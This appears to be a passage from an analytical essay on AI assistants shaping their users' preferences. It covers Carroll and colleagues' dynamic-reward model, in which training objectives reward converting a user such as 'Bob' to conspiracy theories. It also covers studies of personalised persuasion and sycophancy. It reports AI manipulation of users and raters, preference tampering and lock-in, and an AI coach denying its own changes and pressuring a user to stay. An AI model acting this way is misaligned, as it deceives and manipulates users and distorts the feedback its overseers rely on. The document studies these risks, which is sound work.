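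If Klenk is right, disclosure can help with consent without making an influence respectful. Yeung imagines a cafeteria sign explaining that healthier food is displayed more prominently to help customers choose it. She thinks the sign may resolve the problem of concealment, particularly if customers can eat elsewhere, but expects it to make the nudge less effective. One sign is enough for a cafeteria because the layout stays the same from day to day, whereas an assistant's influence may take a different form in every reply.

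### Changes after the agreement

Urquhart and colleagues use a scheme by the writer Stewart Brand, who divided a building into layers by how quickly they change. The structure lasts 60 to 300 years, the outer skin 20 to 30, and services such as plumbing 7 to 15. A busy office may rearrange its rooms about every three years, while furniture and gadgets can move from one minute to the next. ExoBuilding doesn't fit this scheme because the whole room changes every second.

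A fast-changing building therefore exists, but its owner can change only some things about it. Urquhart and colleagues point out that nobody can rewrite the strength of bricks or the ownership of land the way programmers rewrite code. A tenant who has inspected the walls knows a good deal about what she is agreeing to for the next ten years. Programmers can change an assistant after a user has tried it for a week, so her trial shows only how it treated her that week.

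A written notice can't easily fill the gap. Yeung describes a dilemma raised by the privacy scholar Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the manipulation account. A notice detailed enough to inform people would overwhelm them, but a short, plain one would leave out what they needed to know. Yeung also cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy one encounters online would take 244 hours a year. When she wrote, Facebook was changing the algorithm that selects posts for each user's News Feed two or three times a week, so even a diligent reader's knowledge would soon have been out of date.

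An assistant can ask for consent more easily than a sensor-filled building can. European data protection law requires consent to be specific and informed, and lets people withdraw it. Urquhart and colleagues explain that this is hard to arrange in a building, where sensors work in the background, many devices have little or no interface, and several companies may want the data. They suggest that lights, beeps or speech could help. An assistant can already ask the user a question when a change matters, so its provider has less excuse for relying on a notice the user accepted a year ago.

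Slow changes can be harder to notice, and therefore to steer, than quick ones. In *Surrender and control*, the environmental psychologist Ellard describes an AI fitness coach that began by reordering exercises he had arranged to suit the layout of his gym. Later it dropped some exercises, changed the weights, and substituted easier exercises. Ellard could tell because he had designed the original programme and could compare the two. Someone who had let the coach write the programme from the beginning would have had nothing to compare it with.

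A provider can also change an assistant remotely, as OpenAI did when it released and then withdrew a sycophantic update in 2025. A landlord who wants to move a wall has to send builders, and the tenant will notice. But the software that runs an office's lighting and heating can change overnight too, so this is another difference of degree. The difference sometimes benefits the assistant's users, since a company can withdraw a bad update from all of them within days, while the tenants of a badly planned tower may have to live with it for decades.

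### Measurement and experiments

Architects sometimes keep altering their buildings after people have moved in. Thaler and Sunstein report that staff at Amsterdam's Schiphol Airport etched an image of a fly into the urinals, which reduced spillage by 80 percent in trials. Nobody had asked the men to join the experiment, though few would have minded. Pulsa's members experimented more aggressively on visitors to Project Argus.

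Software makes such experiments cheaper and much larger. Yeung describes how Facebook altered the News Feeds of nearly 700,000 users to test whether seeing other people's emotions would change what they posted. Facebook said the users had consented by accepting its terms of service. Critics replied that nobody could reasonably have expected such an experiment when accepting the terms, and Yeung adds that Facebook had probably not thought of it by then either. Facebook could still have told the affected users beforehand and let them opt out.

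People can use an ordinary building without supplying any data, because a wall keeps out the wind whether or not anyone measures the people behind it. An assistant influences people and collects data from them in the same interaction. Ibrahim, Rocher and Valdivia (2024), in *Characterizing and modeling harms from interactions with design patterns in AI interfaces*, point out that each time people use an adaptive system, they give it new information that affects what it does next. An assistant couldn't follow Johnson's rule against measuring the occupants, since it can't answer a question without reading it. It need not keep what it has read, however, and its dependence on data doesn't set it apart from responsive rooms like Brodey's, which also need data from their occupants to work.

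Because a software assistant constantly measures how its user reacts, it may respond to her attempts to correct it. If Alice starts ignoring gentle reassurance, an assistant trained to satisfy her may find another way to reassure her in the same conversation, whereas a shop may take months to rearrange an aisle that shoppers have started avoiding.

### Leaving

An app is usually much easier to leave than a home. Moving house can mean losing a deposit, spending a month packing and changing a child's school, so a tenant may stay without approving of the building. A user who keeps an assistant she could cancel in a few minutes gives somewhat better evidence of consent. Being free to leave doesn't prove consent, though, since casino customers can also leave whenever they like and some stay because they are addicted to gambling.

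This evidence is weaker if the product has changed what the user wants. She may stay because the service is good or because she has lost interest in the alternatives. Yeung quotes the scholar Shoshana Zuboff, who compares Google's tools to the apple in the garden, "impossible to live without" once tasted. Going home also takes a user away from a casino, but not from an assistant on her phone.

Ellard did leave his fitness coach after about a month. In his comic account, it repeatedly begged him for one more chance. This pressure was open, and it was more like the father's guilt trip than anything a building does.

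### Asking the assistant about the assistant

Before he quit, Ellard kept asking the coach to restore his workouts. It gave vague replies and sometimes denied the existence of a workout it had changed. Once it asked him for the exact date and time he had entered it. This is one man's anecdote, and the cause may have been an ordinary software fault. Still, Ellard was relying on the coach for information about its own changes, whereas someone who suspects that his stairs are getting steeper can measure them himself.

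Being able to ask an assistant about its influence could be a great advantage. Suppose Alice types, "Have you been making me worry less about my health?" A well-informed and honest assistant could show her the conversations in which it played down her cholesterol, explain what it had left out, and suggest that she talk to her doctor before deciding anything. She would then know far more about how she had been influenced than Brodey's pupils could learn from their classroom, and she could ask the assistant to behave differently.

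But she is relying on the assistant she wants to check. How much its answer should change her mind depends on how often an assistant that had influenced her would admit it. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 percent chance that it has influenced her, and that an assistant that hadn't would always answer no. If one that had would admit it nine times in ten, a "no" should lower her suspicion to about 9 percent. If it would admit it only one time in ten, a "no" should lower her suspicion only to about 47 percent. To know which figure to use, she needs evidence of the assistant's honesty that doesn't come from the assistant.

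The assistant could also give a false answer without trying to deceive. It may have no access to the old conversations, or its soothing manner may come from training on other people's ratings, in which case nothing in Alice's history would explain it. The settings page would not settle the question either, because it lists only stored memories.

Even after a truthful "yes", Alice would still have to decide whether she minds, using preferences that the assistant may have changed. The family who came to love staying in because of their house have the same problem, but they have to look elsewhere for evidence of whether the house has been good for them, perhaps by asking friends who have stopped seeing them. An assistant can help form Alice's standards, provide the evidence she judges by, and advise her on what to conclude. She is then using the assistant to judge the assistant, which makes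 it different in kind from a building. A house with a built-in voice assistant has this property only because it contains an assistant, so it is not a counterexample.

In this respect, a software assistant does not differ in kind from a human adviser. Patients ask surgeons whether they need surgery, and customers ask salesmen whether they need a new car. They have protections, such as second opinions and the common knowledge that salesmen earn commission. Alice can get a second opinion too, but she may ask her assistant where to find one and how seriously to take it. Another company's assistant would be a better check if it had different faults, but not if its developers had also trained it to please users.

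Klenk and Hancock's *Autonomy and online manipulation* (2019) describes an imaginary app, Breakthrough, that comes close to this situation. It is meant to free users from social convention by reminding them of their goals, pointing out where other people's expectations may have influenced them, and prompting them to reconsider. One user, Cordula, stops seeing several old friends because the friendships now seem merely conventional, and she trains for a triathlon instead. She has reflected on these changes and approves of them. Klenk and Hancock think she is autonomous yet seems manipulated, which would refute Susser and colleagues' claim that manipulation always undermines autonomy.

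Susser and colleagues could answer that Cordula is not manipulated, since the app makes its suggestions openly and she knows what it is for. The story more convincingly illustrates a regress that Klenk and Hancock describe. If Cordula endorses her new life, one can ask how she came to endorse it, then whether those grounds were her own, and so on. They conclude that a theory of autonomy can't demand a clean answer at every step, because then nobody would count as autonomous. But most people who reflect on their lives draw on several sources with different origins. Cordula reflects with the app, and she has dropped some of the friends who might have disagreed with it.

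Outside evidence can interrupt the regress when there is something to measure. Alice can check what the assistant told her about her cholesterol by having a blood test, but she can't use the test to work out how much to care about the result.

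## What an assistant is trained to do when the user's preferences can change

The developers who train Alice's assistant have to put a number on things like how much she should care about her cholesterol, which no blood test can determine. They use a reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and adjust the assistant to make the total as large as possible. The numbers usually come from someone's judgement of what the assistant did. If the assistant can change that judgement, it matters whether the person gives the scores before, during or after the change. Even developers who never think about this choose one of these options by how they collect the scores.

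### Training for a fixed target

*Contextual Multi-Objective Optimization* (Zhou, Chen and He, 2026) describes what developers reward at each stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, which teaches it what people are likely to write but not how to treat a user. Developers then train it to imitate example answers. In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate the model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those judgments, and then train the assistant to write answers that the reward model scores highly. For code and mathematics, developers can use tests or proof checkers instead of ratings, and they often reward agents for finishing long tasks.

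Unlike a proof checker, human raters can be swayed by how an answer is written, and Zhou and colleagues warn that ratings may favour answers that are reassuring but false. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on the method, points out that preferences constantly drift, while a reward model turns each answer into a single number. Developers may also treat a rater's judgements as independent of one another, although earlier judgements may have changed what the rater expects.

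Some researchers influence raters on purpose. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) studies how to get people to express their preferences in a way that fits the mathematical model used in training. One such model assumes that people prefer the clip of behaviour that collects more reward, and another assumes that they prefer the clip with fewer missed opportunities. This influence is meant to make the ratings easier to interpret, not to change what the raters want.

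Changes in a user's preferences are less of a problem when the assistant doesn't cause them. *BECON* (2026) deals with agents that can observe only part of how their objectives and budgets change while they work. Such an agent has to notice the changes and adapt, like a caterer whose guests have stopped eating meat. But a caterer who can put the guests off meat, and earns more from vegetarian meals, has a reason to do so. The computer scientist Stuart Russell warned in *Human Compatible* (2019) that if developers simply train a system to satisfy people's future preferences, it will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

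### A model in which the person can change

Carroll and colleagues, who include Russell, expressed this warning mathematically. They started from the Markov decision process, the standard description of a system that acts step by step. It consists of a set of states *S* (the possible situations), a set of actions *A*, a transition function *T* that gives the probability of each next state, and a reward function *R* that scores each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward over *H* steps, where *H* is called the horizon.

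The paper's version, the dynamic-reward Markov decision process, adds a set Θ of possible cognitive states for the person. A cognitive state θ covers everything about the person that affects how they judge the system, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. The transition function becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), the probability that the situation becomes *s*′ and the person's cognitive state becomes θ′, given the current situation *s*, the current cognitive state θ and the system's action *a*. The model represents influence by letting the person's next cognitive state depend on what the system does.

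The model replaces the single reward function with a family of them, one for each cognitive state θ. *R*θ(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the score that a person in state θ would give to the step in which the system does *a* in situation *s* and *s*′ follows. People can also score steps that they would live through in a different cognitive state. For example, both worried Alice and contented Alice can judge a day on which contented Alice eats burgers. Each step therefore has as many scores as there are cognitive states, and the model does not specify which one to use.

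Developers still have to choose how to score an assistant's effects even if they treat θ as part of the situation, so that one reward function covers everything. Carroll and colleagues argue that this approach may mean that the person's cognitive state at each moment determines the score for that moment, which is a substantive choice and often a bad one. Otherwise, it leaves the choice open. They also prove that whatever way of scoring whole histories developers choose, they can then rewrite the problem as an ordinary one with a single reward function.

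### Turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist

Their main example has two cognitive states and two actions. At each step, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. If it shows them, he will be a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it does nothing, he will be his original self. The two Bobs score the actions as follows:

| Who is judging | The system does nothing | The system shows conspiracy theories |
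|---|---|---|
| Original Bob | 10 | −100 |
| Altered Bob | −100 | 100 |

Original Bob wants the system never to show him this material, even when he would enjoy it, while altered Bob wants it always to show him the material, even if he stops believing. No policy is best by both sets of scores. Carroll and colleagues call this normative ambiguity.

Suppose the developers score each step by Bob's preferences at that step. Carroll and colleagues call this the real-time reward. Recommendation systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to using it, because each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The first exposure scores −100 because original Bob judges it, and each of the remaining *H* − 1 exposures scores 100 because altered Bob does. The total is −100 + 100(*H* − 1), or 100*H* − 200, while doing nothing scores 10*H*. Over two steps, influence scores 0 and inaction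 20. Over three, influence scores 100 and inaction 30, and each further step widens the gap by 90. At any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy is therefore to change Bob's preferences immediately and keep them changed.

One defence of this result is that, if the numbers are right, Bob ends up far more pleased than he would have been, and original Bob's dislike may be a prejudice he would be better off without. This defence requires the two Bobs' numbers to be on the same scale, so that 100 from one can outweigh −100 from the other. Original Bob could also protect himself by reporting a penalty that grows with the horizon and is large enough to outweigh the gain from conversion. Altered Bob could then raise his own numbers, original Bob could raise his again, and so on without end.

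In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, influencing the person is harder to defend. The person's initial self gives inaction a score of 5 and influence 0, while the influenced self gives them 25 and 20. Both selves prefer inaction, but the influenced self scores both options higher. Over ten steps, leaving the person alone earns 50. Influencing the person at every step except the last earns 0 + 8 × 20 + 25 = 185. Training on the real-time reward would therefore favour a policy that both selves reject. Carroll and colleagues think the system should respect the person's autonomy here, since the two selves agree.

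### What counts as influence

Carroll and colleagues judge how far a system has changed someone by comparison with an inaction policy, under which the system always does nothing. Under this policy, the person's cognitive states follow some sequence θ₀, θ₁, θ₂ and so on, or one of several possible sequences with different probabilities. Another policy influences the person if it changes those probabilities.

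An objective creates an influence incentive if every policy that is optimal for it influences the person. If even one optimal policy doesn't influence Bob, the developers can choose it without giving up any reward. With the numbers above and a horizon of three, every optimal policy influences Bob.

By this definition, a system can influence people by keeping them the same. If Bob would have lost interest in conspiracy theories on his own, a system that keeps him interested has influenced him, even though surveys before and after would show no change. *BECON*'s agents do not influence the person if nothing they do affects the drift, because the person then changes in the same way under every policy.

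A training objective can create an incentive to influence people without anyone intending it. Susser and colleagues required intention for manipulation, but here it is enough that successful training would change people's preferences. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a system rewarded only for acting randomly. If random behaviour happens to change people, the objective creates an influence incentive, even though the reward doesn't depend on people's preferences. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) had already examined how systems might manipulate people without their designers intending it.

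An influence incentive isn't necessarily bad. The definition covers objectives that can't be fully met without changing someone, whether or not the change is welcome.

### Asking Bob at the end or at the beginning

A "final reward" lets the person at the end judge the whole experience. One reason to use it is that people often understand an experience better afterwards. But it favors influence over inaction even in shorter interactions. With only one step, converting Bob scores 100, because altered Bob is the judge and original Bob's −100 is not counted, while doing nothing scores 10. Over *H* steps, influence scores 100*H* and inaction 10*H*.

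Carroll and colleagues compare ordinary RLHF to this objective. A rater judges an answer after reading all of it, and by then the answer may have affected the rater's standards. An answer can therefore earn a better rating by flattering the rater, sounding authoritative or hiding information. For the comparison to work, Carroll and colleagues have to treat each fragment of text as a step and imagine that the rater's views change slightly with each one.

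The opposite choice is to judge everything by the user's initial preferences and ignore their later views. Under this "initial reward", the best policy is to leave original Bob alone. But if he is already a conspiracy theorist when the developers record his preferences, the best policy is to keep him one, and to convert him again if he later stops believing, whatever he then says. This entrenching of a user's earlier preferences against a later change of mind is called lock-in.

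Carroll and colleagues describe how lock-in might happen in therapy. Developers learn how a user called Charlie wants a chatbot to behave when he approves of his own unhealthy patterns of thought. They then train the chatbot over long simulated conversations to satisfy those preferences. The chatbot may keep encouraging the patterns even if Charlie would otherwise have begun to question them. Asking him again every few months might not help, since he may repeat views that the chatbot has kept in place.

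Judging an assistant by the user's initial preferences may not even preserve those preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but an assistant could motivate him to. Once he lives as a poet, he will hate it and score each further step at −10. But his initial preferences give the poet's life a high score, so the best policy under the initial reward is to push him into that life and keep him there, even though he will no longer want to write.

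When the assistant is trained on the final reward, the best policy encourages Derek to live as a poet until the last step and then stops. He goes back to admiring poets, so at the end he approves of having lived as one.

### Eight ways of scoring

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. They differ in whose preferences are used to score each step and, in one case, in how far into the future the scores are added up.

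| Objective | Whose preferences count | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each step | Converting Bob pays from three steps on |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for every step | Converting Bob pays at once |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start, for every step | Lock-in, and Derek becomes an unhappy poet |
| Natural shifts reward | Those the person would have had at each step without the system | No credit for improving on that development, and Derek still becomes a poet |
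| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each step, but they must develop as they would have without the system | Rules out good influence and often leaves only inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Clickbait still pays, and the system can't plan |
| Privileged reward | Those of one self that the developers treat as authoritative | Somebody has to choose that self, and the system may still change the person into another |
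| ParetoUD | Those of every possible self, each of whom must find the result at least as good as inaction | Often leaves only inaction |

The natural shifts reward avoids lock-in by letting people's standards change as they would have without the assistant. If Charlie would have begun to doubt himself in the spring, the chatbot's reward changes in the spring too. But Derek would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant, so the reward still favors pushing him into it. The assistant can therefore still be rewarded for changing people, even when it is judged by preferences it did not influence.

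The constrained version forbids changing the user's preferences. Zhou and colleagues give a general argument for such limits. If developers combine everything in a weighted sum, a large enough gain in one quantity can offset any loss in another, so an answer can be persuasive enough to make up for being manipulative. They think some requirements should be constraints that apply regardless of how helpful an answer is.

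In Bob's case, suppose the developers keep the real-time reward but subtract 50 for each exposure to conspiracy theories. Influence then yields a total reward of 50*H* − 200, which exceeds 10*H* after the fifth step instead of the second, so the penalty only delays the conversion. A penalty of 90 or more would prevent it at any horizon, but the developers would need to know Bob's scores in both cognitive states to set it. A constraint works without that knowledge, but it would also stop a tutor from getting a pupil to like algebra.

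The privileged reward is the natural choice for anyone who thinks one of the user's selves knows better, and in Bob's case most people would pick the original Bob. But Carroll and colleagues describe another user, Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI trainer can nudge her to exercise or do nothing. Tired Diana scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once she has exercised and feels energised, she scores nudges at 100 and being left alone at −100. These are the same numbers as Bob's, but many people would side with energised Diana over the original, tired one. They might also hesitate, since she may have good reason to want to be left alone when she is tired.

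A formula that takes only these numbers as input can't favour both the original Bob's preferences and the energised Diana's, because the inputs are the same in both cases. Developers could write a separate rule for each case, but a general assistant will encounter thousands of cases that nobody foresaw. It would need information that the scores leave out, such as how conspiracy theories and exercise each change what people want.

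### Requiring every possible self to agree

Carroll and colleagues designed the last objective in the table, ParetoUD, to avoid choosing between a person's possible selves. It first requires "unambiguous desirability" (UD), which means that a policy must score at least as high as inaction under every cognitive state the person could reach. Among the policies that pass, the system may follow any that is Pareto efficient, meaning that it can't be improved for one self without making it worse for another.

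The condition extends a proposal by the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, who thought people should judge a nudge beneficial both before and after it happens, since an illegitimate nudge might lead them to approve of it later.

The rule sometimes allows a good deal of influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and a system could talk Taylor into either. Taylor would prefer whichever career the system encouraged, but every version of Taylor agrees that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either one. It doesn't have to compare Taylor's happiness as a cook with Taylor's happiness as a teacher, because each self only compares the outcome with inaction.

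The rule permits only inaction with Bob. Each conspiracy theory shown to him lowers original Bob's total by 110 compared with doing nothing, so original Bob vetoes any policy that shows even one. Diana's trainer may not nudge her either, because tired Diana objects. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the rule is often this strict, and suggest that when it permits only inaction, developers should ask whether to build the system.

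The rule also gives a veto to selves who may never exist. If the system could turn Taylor into someone who loved being undecided, that possible Taylor could block both careers, even if no policy under consideration would produce such a person. The more ways a system has to change people, the less the rule may allow it to do for them. For example, if an assistant could talk Alice into almost anything, the rule might forbid it from persuading her to eat vegetables.

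### Short and long horizons

The system gained from converting Bob only after three steps, which suggests that developers could protect him by training systems to look only a step or two ahead. Carroll and colleagues' main theorem supports part of this idea. It covers cases in which the person has two possible cognitive states, the effects of each action are certain, and the change from the first state to the second is permanent. The person scores each step using the preferences they have at that step. If some policy, once the change has happened, earns a higher average reward per step than the best policy that never causes the change, then every optimal policy over a long enough horizon causes it.

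The reason is that the change causes a fixed loss once, while the gain comes at every later step, so any steady gain, however small, eventually exceeds the loss. Bob's case doesn't quite fit the theorem, because he recovers when the system stops, but the arithmetic is the same. Suppose altered Bob scored each conspiracy theory at 11 instead of 100, compared with the 10 that original Bob gives to being left alone. The total would be −100 + 11(*H* − 1), which exceeds 10*H* once *H* is more than 111. If each step were a day, an objective that ran for four months would reward converting him to gain one extra point a day.

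A short horizon isn't safe either, as clickbait shows. A misleading headline gets a click today but leaves the user disillusioned, so later recommendations please them less. A system that optimizes only for the next step shows the clickbait. One with a longer horizon takes the later losses into account, so it mostly shows ordinary news and turns to clickbait only at the last step, when there are no later recommendations to affect. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons, and its tests went well. But a longer horizon might also allow a system to build up an addictive habit over many weeks and be rewarded for it.

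Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether systems should have shorter or longer horizons. David Krueger and colleagues argued in 2020 for keeping systems short-sighted, while others found that influence can raise a system's score within a single step, or recommended longer horizons to remove influence. Carroll and colleagues explain the disagreement by separating three effects of a longer horizon. It gives a system time for kinds of influence that take many steps, gives each kind more time to make up for any score lost in exerting it, and gives the harmful consequences more time to show up in the score.

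All three effects appear in one of their calculations. Doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence takes effect only after the first step and gives −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, falling by one each time as its appeal wears off. With a horizon of one step, the system can't influence the person at all. From two to five steps it can, but influence totals less than inaction. At six steps, influence totals 10 and inaction 6. Influence still has the higher total at 15 steps, by 19 to 15, but at 16 steps it has fallen to 15 and inaction has reached 16. A developer who lengthened the horizon from five steps to ten, hoping to make the system take account of later harm, would instead create an incentive to influence the person.

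It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube chose only one video at a time, but it did so by predicting how long the viewer would go on watching during the whole session. Carroll and colleagues show that if engineers repeatedly release such a system and retrain it on viewers' responses, and if its predictions are accurate enough, the process produces the same policy as training with a long horizon. Krueger and colleagues had warned that a supposedly short-sighted system might accidentally learn the value of influence from its training setup. In 2023, Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Charles Evans used the term "user tampering" for recommendation systems that change users to earn more from them later.

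### From the model to real assistants

These examples don't prove that a deployed assistant is learning how to change its users. Carroll and colleagues knew every score and the effect of every action in them, so they could calculate the best policy exactly. Real training only approximates the best policy, and it can reinforce a way of influencing people only if the system tries it during training. Experiments are needed to find out whether that happens. *Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes some in which systems were trained to get a thumbs-up from users.

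Ordinary RLHF also gives an assistant less incentive to change a user's preferences over time than Bob's story suggests. If developers score one reply at a time, the assistant gets no credit for influencing a user now so that they will be pleased next month. The raters may also be people hired to compare answers, in which case any incentive is to influence them, though whatever wins over a rater may well win over a user too. But users became raters themselves when OpenAI added their thumbs-up ratings to its training in 2025. Rewarding an agent for the outcome of a long task also gives it credit for the later effects of its earlier actions.

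In the model, influence also includes some things that most people would call information. If an assistant correctly tells Alice that grapefruit can interact with her cholesterol medicine, she will judge its breakfast suggestions differently. Her θ has changed, as it would have if the assistant had lied. Carroll and colleagues would rather not treat a change of belief as a change of preference, but current methods for learning what people want can't reliably separate the two.

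Carroll and colleagues doubt that better methods would find a single set of true preferences that Bob has had all along. Researchers would have to correct for every bias in what people say and do, or else consult people who are fully informed and perfectly calm, an ideal state that nobody reaches. Even if such preferences exist, developers will have to work with users' answers, which change.

Kanwal and Tran build on the model but divide θ into immediate wants, practical goals, commitments that belong to a person's identity, and broad values, all of which can change and can conflict. An assistant that makes Alice want a burger tonight therefore does something different from one that makes her stop thinking of herself as someone who looks after her health. They also judge how preferences develop instead of picking one moment's preferences to satisfy. For example, the development should be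 coherent, and the person should endorse it on reflection. This would help distinguish Diana from Bob, but someone still has to decide what counts as endorsing a change on reflection, and a converted Bob may have reflected at length.

In the original model, people score actions and their results, so they can't directly judge a change from one cognitive state to another. Alice can give soothing a low score, but she can't separately say that she would mind becoming someone who needs no soothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest letting people score the change itself, which would bring in the second-order preferences that the model mostly leaves out.

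The baseline is also a problem because "doing nothing" has no obvious meaning for an assistant. It might mean refusing to answer, giving everyone the same answer, or not existing, in which case Alice might have asked her sister or searched the web. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues count ordinary news as inaction, and admit that this is somewhat arbitrary. Researchers who study social media have compared recommendation systems with chronological feeds, random recommendations, rival systems and no platform. The same system could count as influencing people under one baseline but not another.

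People are still influenced when an assistant does nothing. If the trainer doesn't act, Diana stays on the couch with her phone, where other companies' systems choose what she sees next. In the model, any change those systems cause in her counts as her natural development, which is the baseline for measuring the trainer's influence.

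## What studies show about assistants changing their users

Experimenters can partly make up for the missing baseline by comparing users with other people. They randomly assign participants to one assistant, a different assistant or none, and attribute later differences between the groups to what each group received. The result depends on the comparison, since a chatbot may seem influential when compared with no chatbot but harmless when compared with another one.

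The findings also depend on what the studies measure. If Alice orders a burger after talking to her assistant, the conversation may have changed a decision. If she also comes to believe that her doctor worries too much about cholesterol, it has changed an attitude. To find a lasting change in her preferences, researchers would have to ask her months later, when she was no longer using the assistant, what she cared about most. Most of the experiments from 2025 and 2026 measured decisions or attitudes, often within minutes of a chat.

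### Personalisation and repeated use

Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a direct test of personalisation in September 2026. The 992 people in their analysis talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. For one group, the chatbot had no memory of earlier conversations. For another, it received a summary of them. For the third, it used a character sketch that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had written from each person's answers to a long questionnaire about their life, hobbies and personality.

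Participants felt closer to the chatbot with each session, by an effect size of 0.19. An effect size is a difference divided by a standard deviation, and by convention 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The increase was about the same in all three groups. Averaged over the five days, the group with memory was ahead of the group without personalisation by only 0.03 and the questionnaire group by 0.08. The researchers could not distinguish either difference from chance. Ratings of the chatbot's competence and usefulness also rose, by 0.15 and 0.12 per session, whichever version people used. These effect sizes are somewhat inflated because Akbulut and colleagues divided by the variation left after accounting for each person's usual level, which is smaller than the ordinary standard deviation.

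Personalisation made more difference to what people told the chatbot. The groups described their conversations as equally intimate, but a count of the personal details in their messages averaged 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without personalisation, an effect size of 0.25 that narrowly missed statistical significance. The count also rose slightly faster with memory, by 0.08 per session. People may have disclosed more without noticing, though the evidence is weak.

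On the first day, both personalised chatbots made people less inclined to take advice, by 0.35 with memory and 0.41 with the questionnaire. The chatbot with memory had not yet stored any information about users, so such information can't have put them off. But it already had instructions for personalising its replies, which Akbulut and colleagues think may explain the difference. Willingness to take advice then rose in every group, and fastest in the questionnaire group.

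By the end of the study, participants were more comfortable asking a chatbot for personal advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people fell in the memory and unpersonalised groups but not in the questionnaire group, which ended up more comfortable asking experts than the unpersonalised group (by 0.29). Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot working from a questionnaire feels more like a machine, so it competes less with human advisers.

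Participants also became more accepting of telling a chatbot intimate things and seeking friendship from one. Every group used an AI, so the trial can't separate the chatbot's effect from that of spending a week answering questions about chatbots. The trial does give some reason to doubt that personalisation is the main cause, since a chatbot that forgot everything overnight produced most of the same changes. But five days may be too short for memory to matter, and the researchers told their models not to guess at anything participants hadn't stated. Commercial assistants may have years of conversations to draw on and no such restriction.

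### Changed decisions without changed opinions of the AI

Personalised arguments had a clearer effect on a decision in *Annie, Are You Okay?* (Rahman, Cowan and Desai, 2026). The researchers chose three drug companies that could reasonably be ranked in any order, anonymised them, and asked 240 American investors to rank them as long-term investments. Each investor then discussed the companies with a chatbot that argued for a ranking fixed in advance, and ranked them again.

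The experiment varied two kinds of personalisation separately. For half the participants, the chatbot matched its style to their personality, for example by using exclamation marks and emojis with extraverts. It also tied every reply to a fact about the participant's life, such as their job, income or household, for half the participants. The chatbot used the same evidence about the companies and the same order of arguments in every version.

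Rahman and colleagues found that 59.2 percent of people changed their ranking of stocks when a chatbot tied its arguments to their circumstances, compared with 35.0 percent when it did not. People also moved closer to the chatbot's own ranking, by an average of 1.48 with tailored arguments and 0.98 without. The distance between two rankings is the total number of places by which the stocks' positions differ, so swapping two neighbouring stocks counts as 2, and the maximum is 4. Matching people's style had no reliable effect.

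Tailoring made no detectable difference to seven ratings of the chatbot, which covered the quality of its answers, whether its ranking was right, its intelligence and likeability, two kinds of trust, and whether people would use it again. A company that monitored only such ratings would have missed the effect. Participants could tell that the chatbot was using information about them, and their sense of having been influenced rose from 4.46 to 5.20 on a 7-point scale, but they still changed their rankings.

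There is some evidence that these changes were limited to participants' decisions. Participants also rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to invest in each company. The gap in ratings between the chatbot's favourite and least favourite companies shifted by 27.6 points with tailored arguments and 27.4 without. Tailoring may have changed close rankings without making anyone much keener to invest. The transcript was also still on the screen when participants ranked the companies a second time, and nobody asked them again the next day.

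The experiment had no group that ranked the stocks twice without talking to the chatbot. When the chatbot used neither kind of personalisation, 26.7 percent of people still changed their minds, and some of them might have done so after just reading the company profiles for ten minutes. The missing group doesn't affect the comparison between tailored and untailored arguments, but without it the total effect of talking to the chatbot is unknown.

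### Political attitudes a month later

Personalisation did much less in the largest set of experiments on persuasion by AI. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults rate their agreement with political statements before and after a conversation with one of 19 language models told to argue for a particular side. The researchers compared the results with those of people who had no persuasive conversation.

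Researchers tried several ways of giving the models personal information about people, including their starting opinions, reasons, age and party. On average this increased persuasion by 0.43 points on a 100-point scale, and no version added more than 1. Telling a model to use plenty of facts and evidence worked far better, moving people by 10.60 points, compared with 8.34 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

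The two experiments on tailored arguments may disagree less than they seem to. A half-point shift can reverse someone's ranking of two stocks they like almost equally, but leave a political opinion roughly where it was. Tailoring also made no detectable difference to the investors on the 0-to-100 scale that most resembles the political one. Income and age directly affect which shares suit a person, so a reply that mentions these details may be giving a relevant reason. The investors knew nothing about "Company B" beforehand, whereas many people have held their views on immigration for years.

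Unlike most researchers in this field, Hackenburg and colleagues measured some of their participants' attitudes again a month later. Their conversations with GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, had lasted about nine minutes, and between 36 and 42 percent of the immediate effect remained.

A change of attitude can last even if the person's values stay the same. For example, someone who learns that a tax would raise more money than she thought may start to support it because she always wanted better hospitals. To show that her preferences had changed, the researchers would have needed to find that she cared more about hospitals, or less about her own income, than before.

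### Advice that takes the user's side

A chatbot can also influence people without having a position of its own, by telling them they are right. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than human advisers did. It then tested the effects of such advice in three experiments with 2,405 people.

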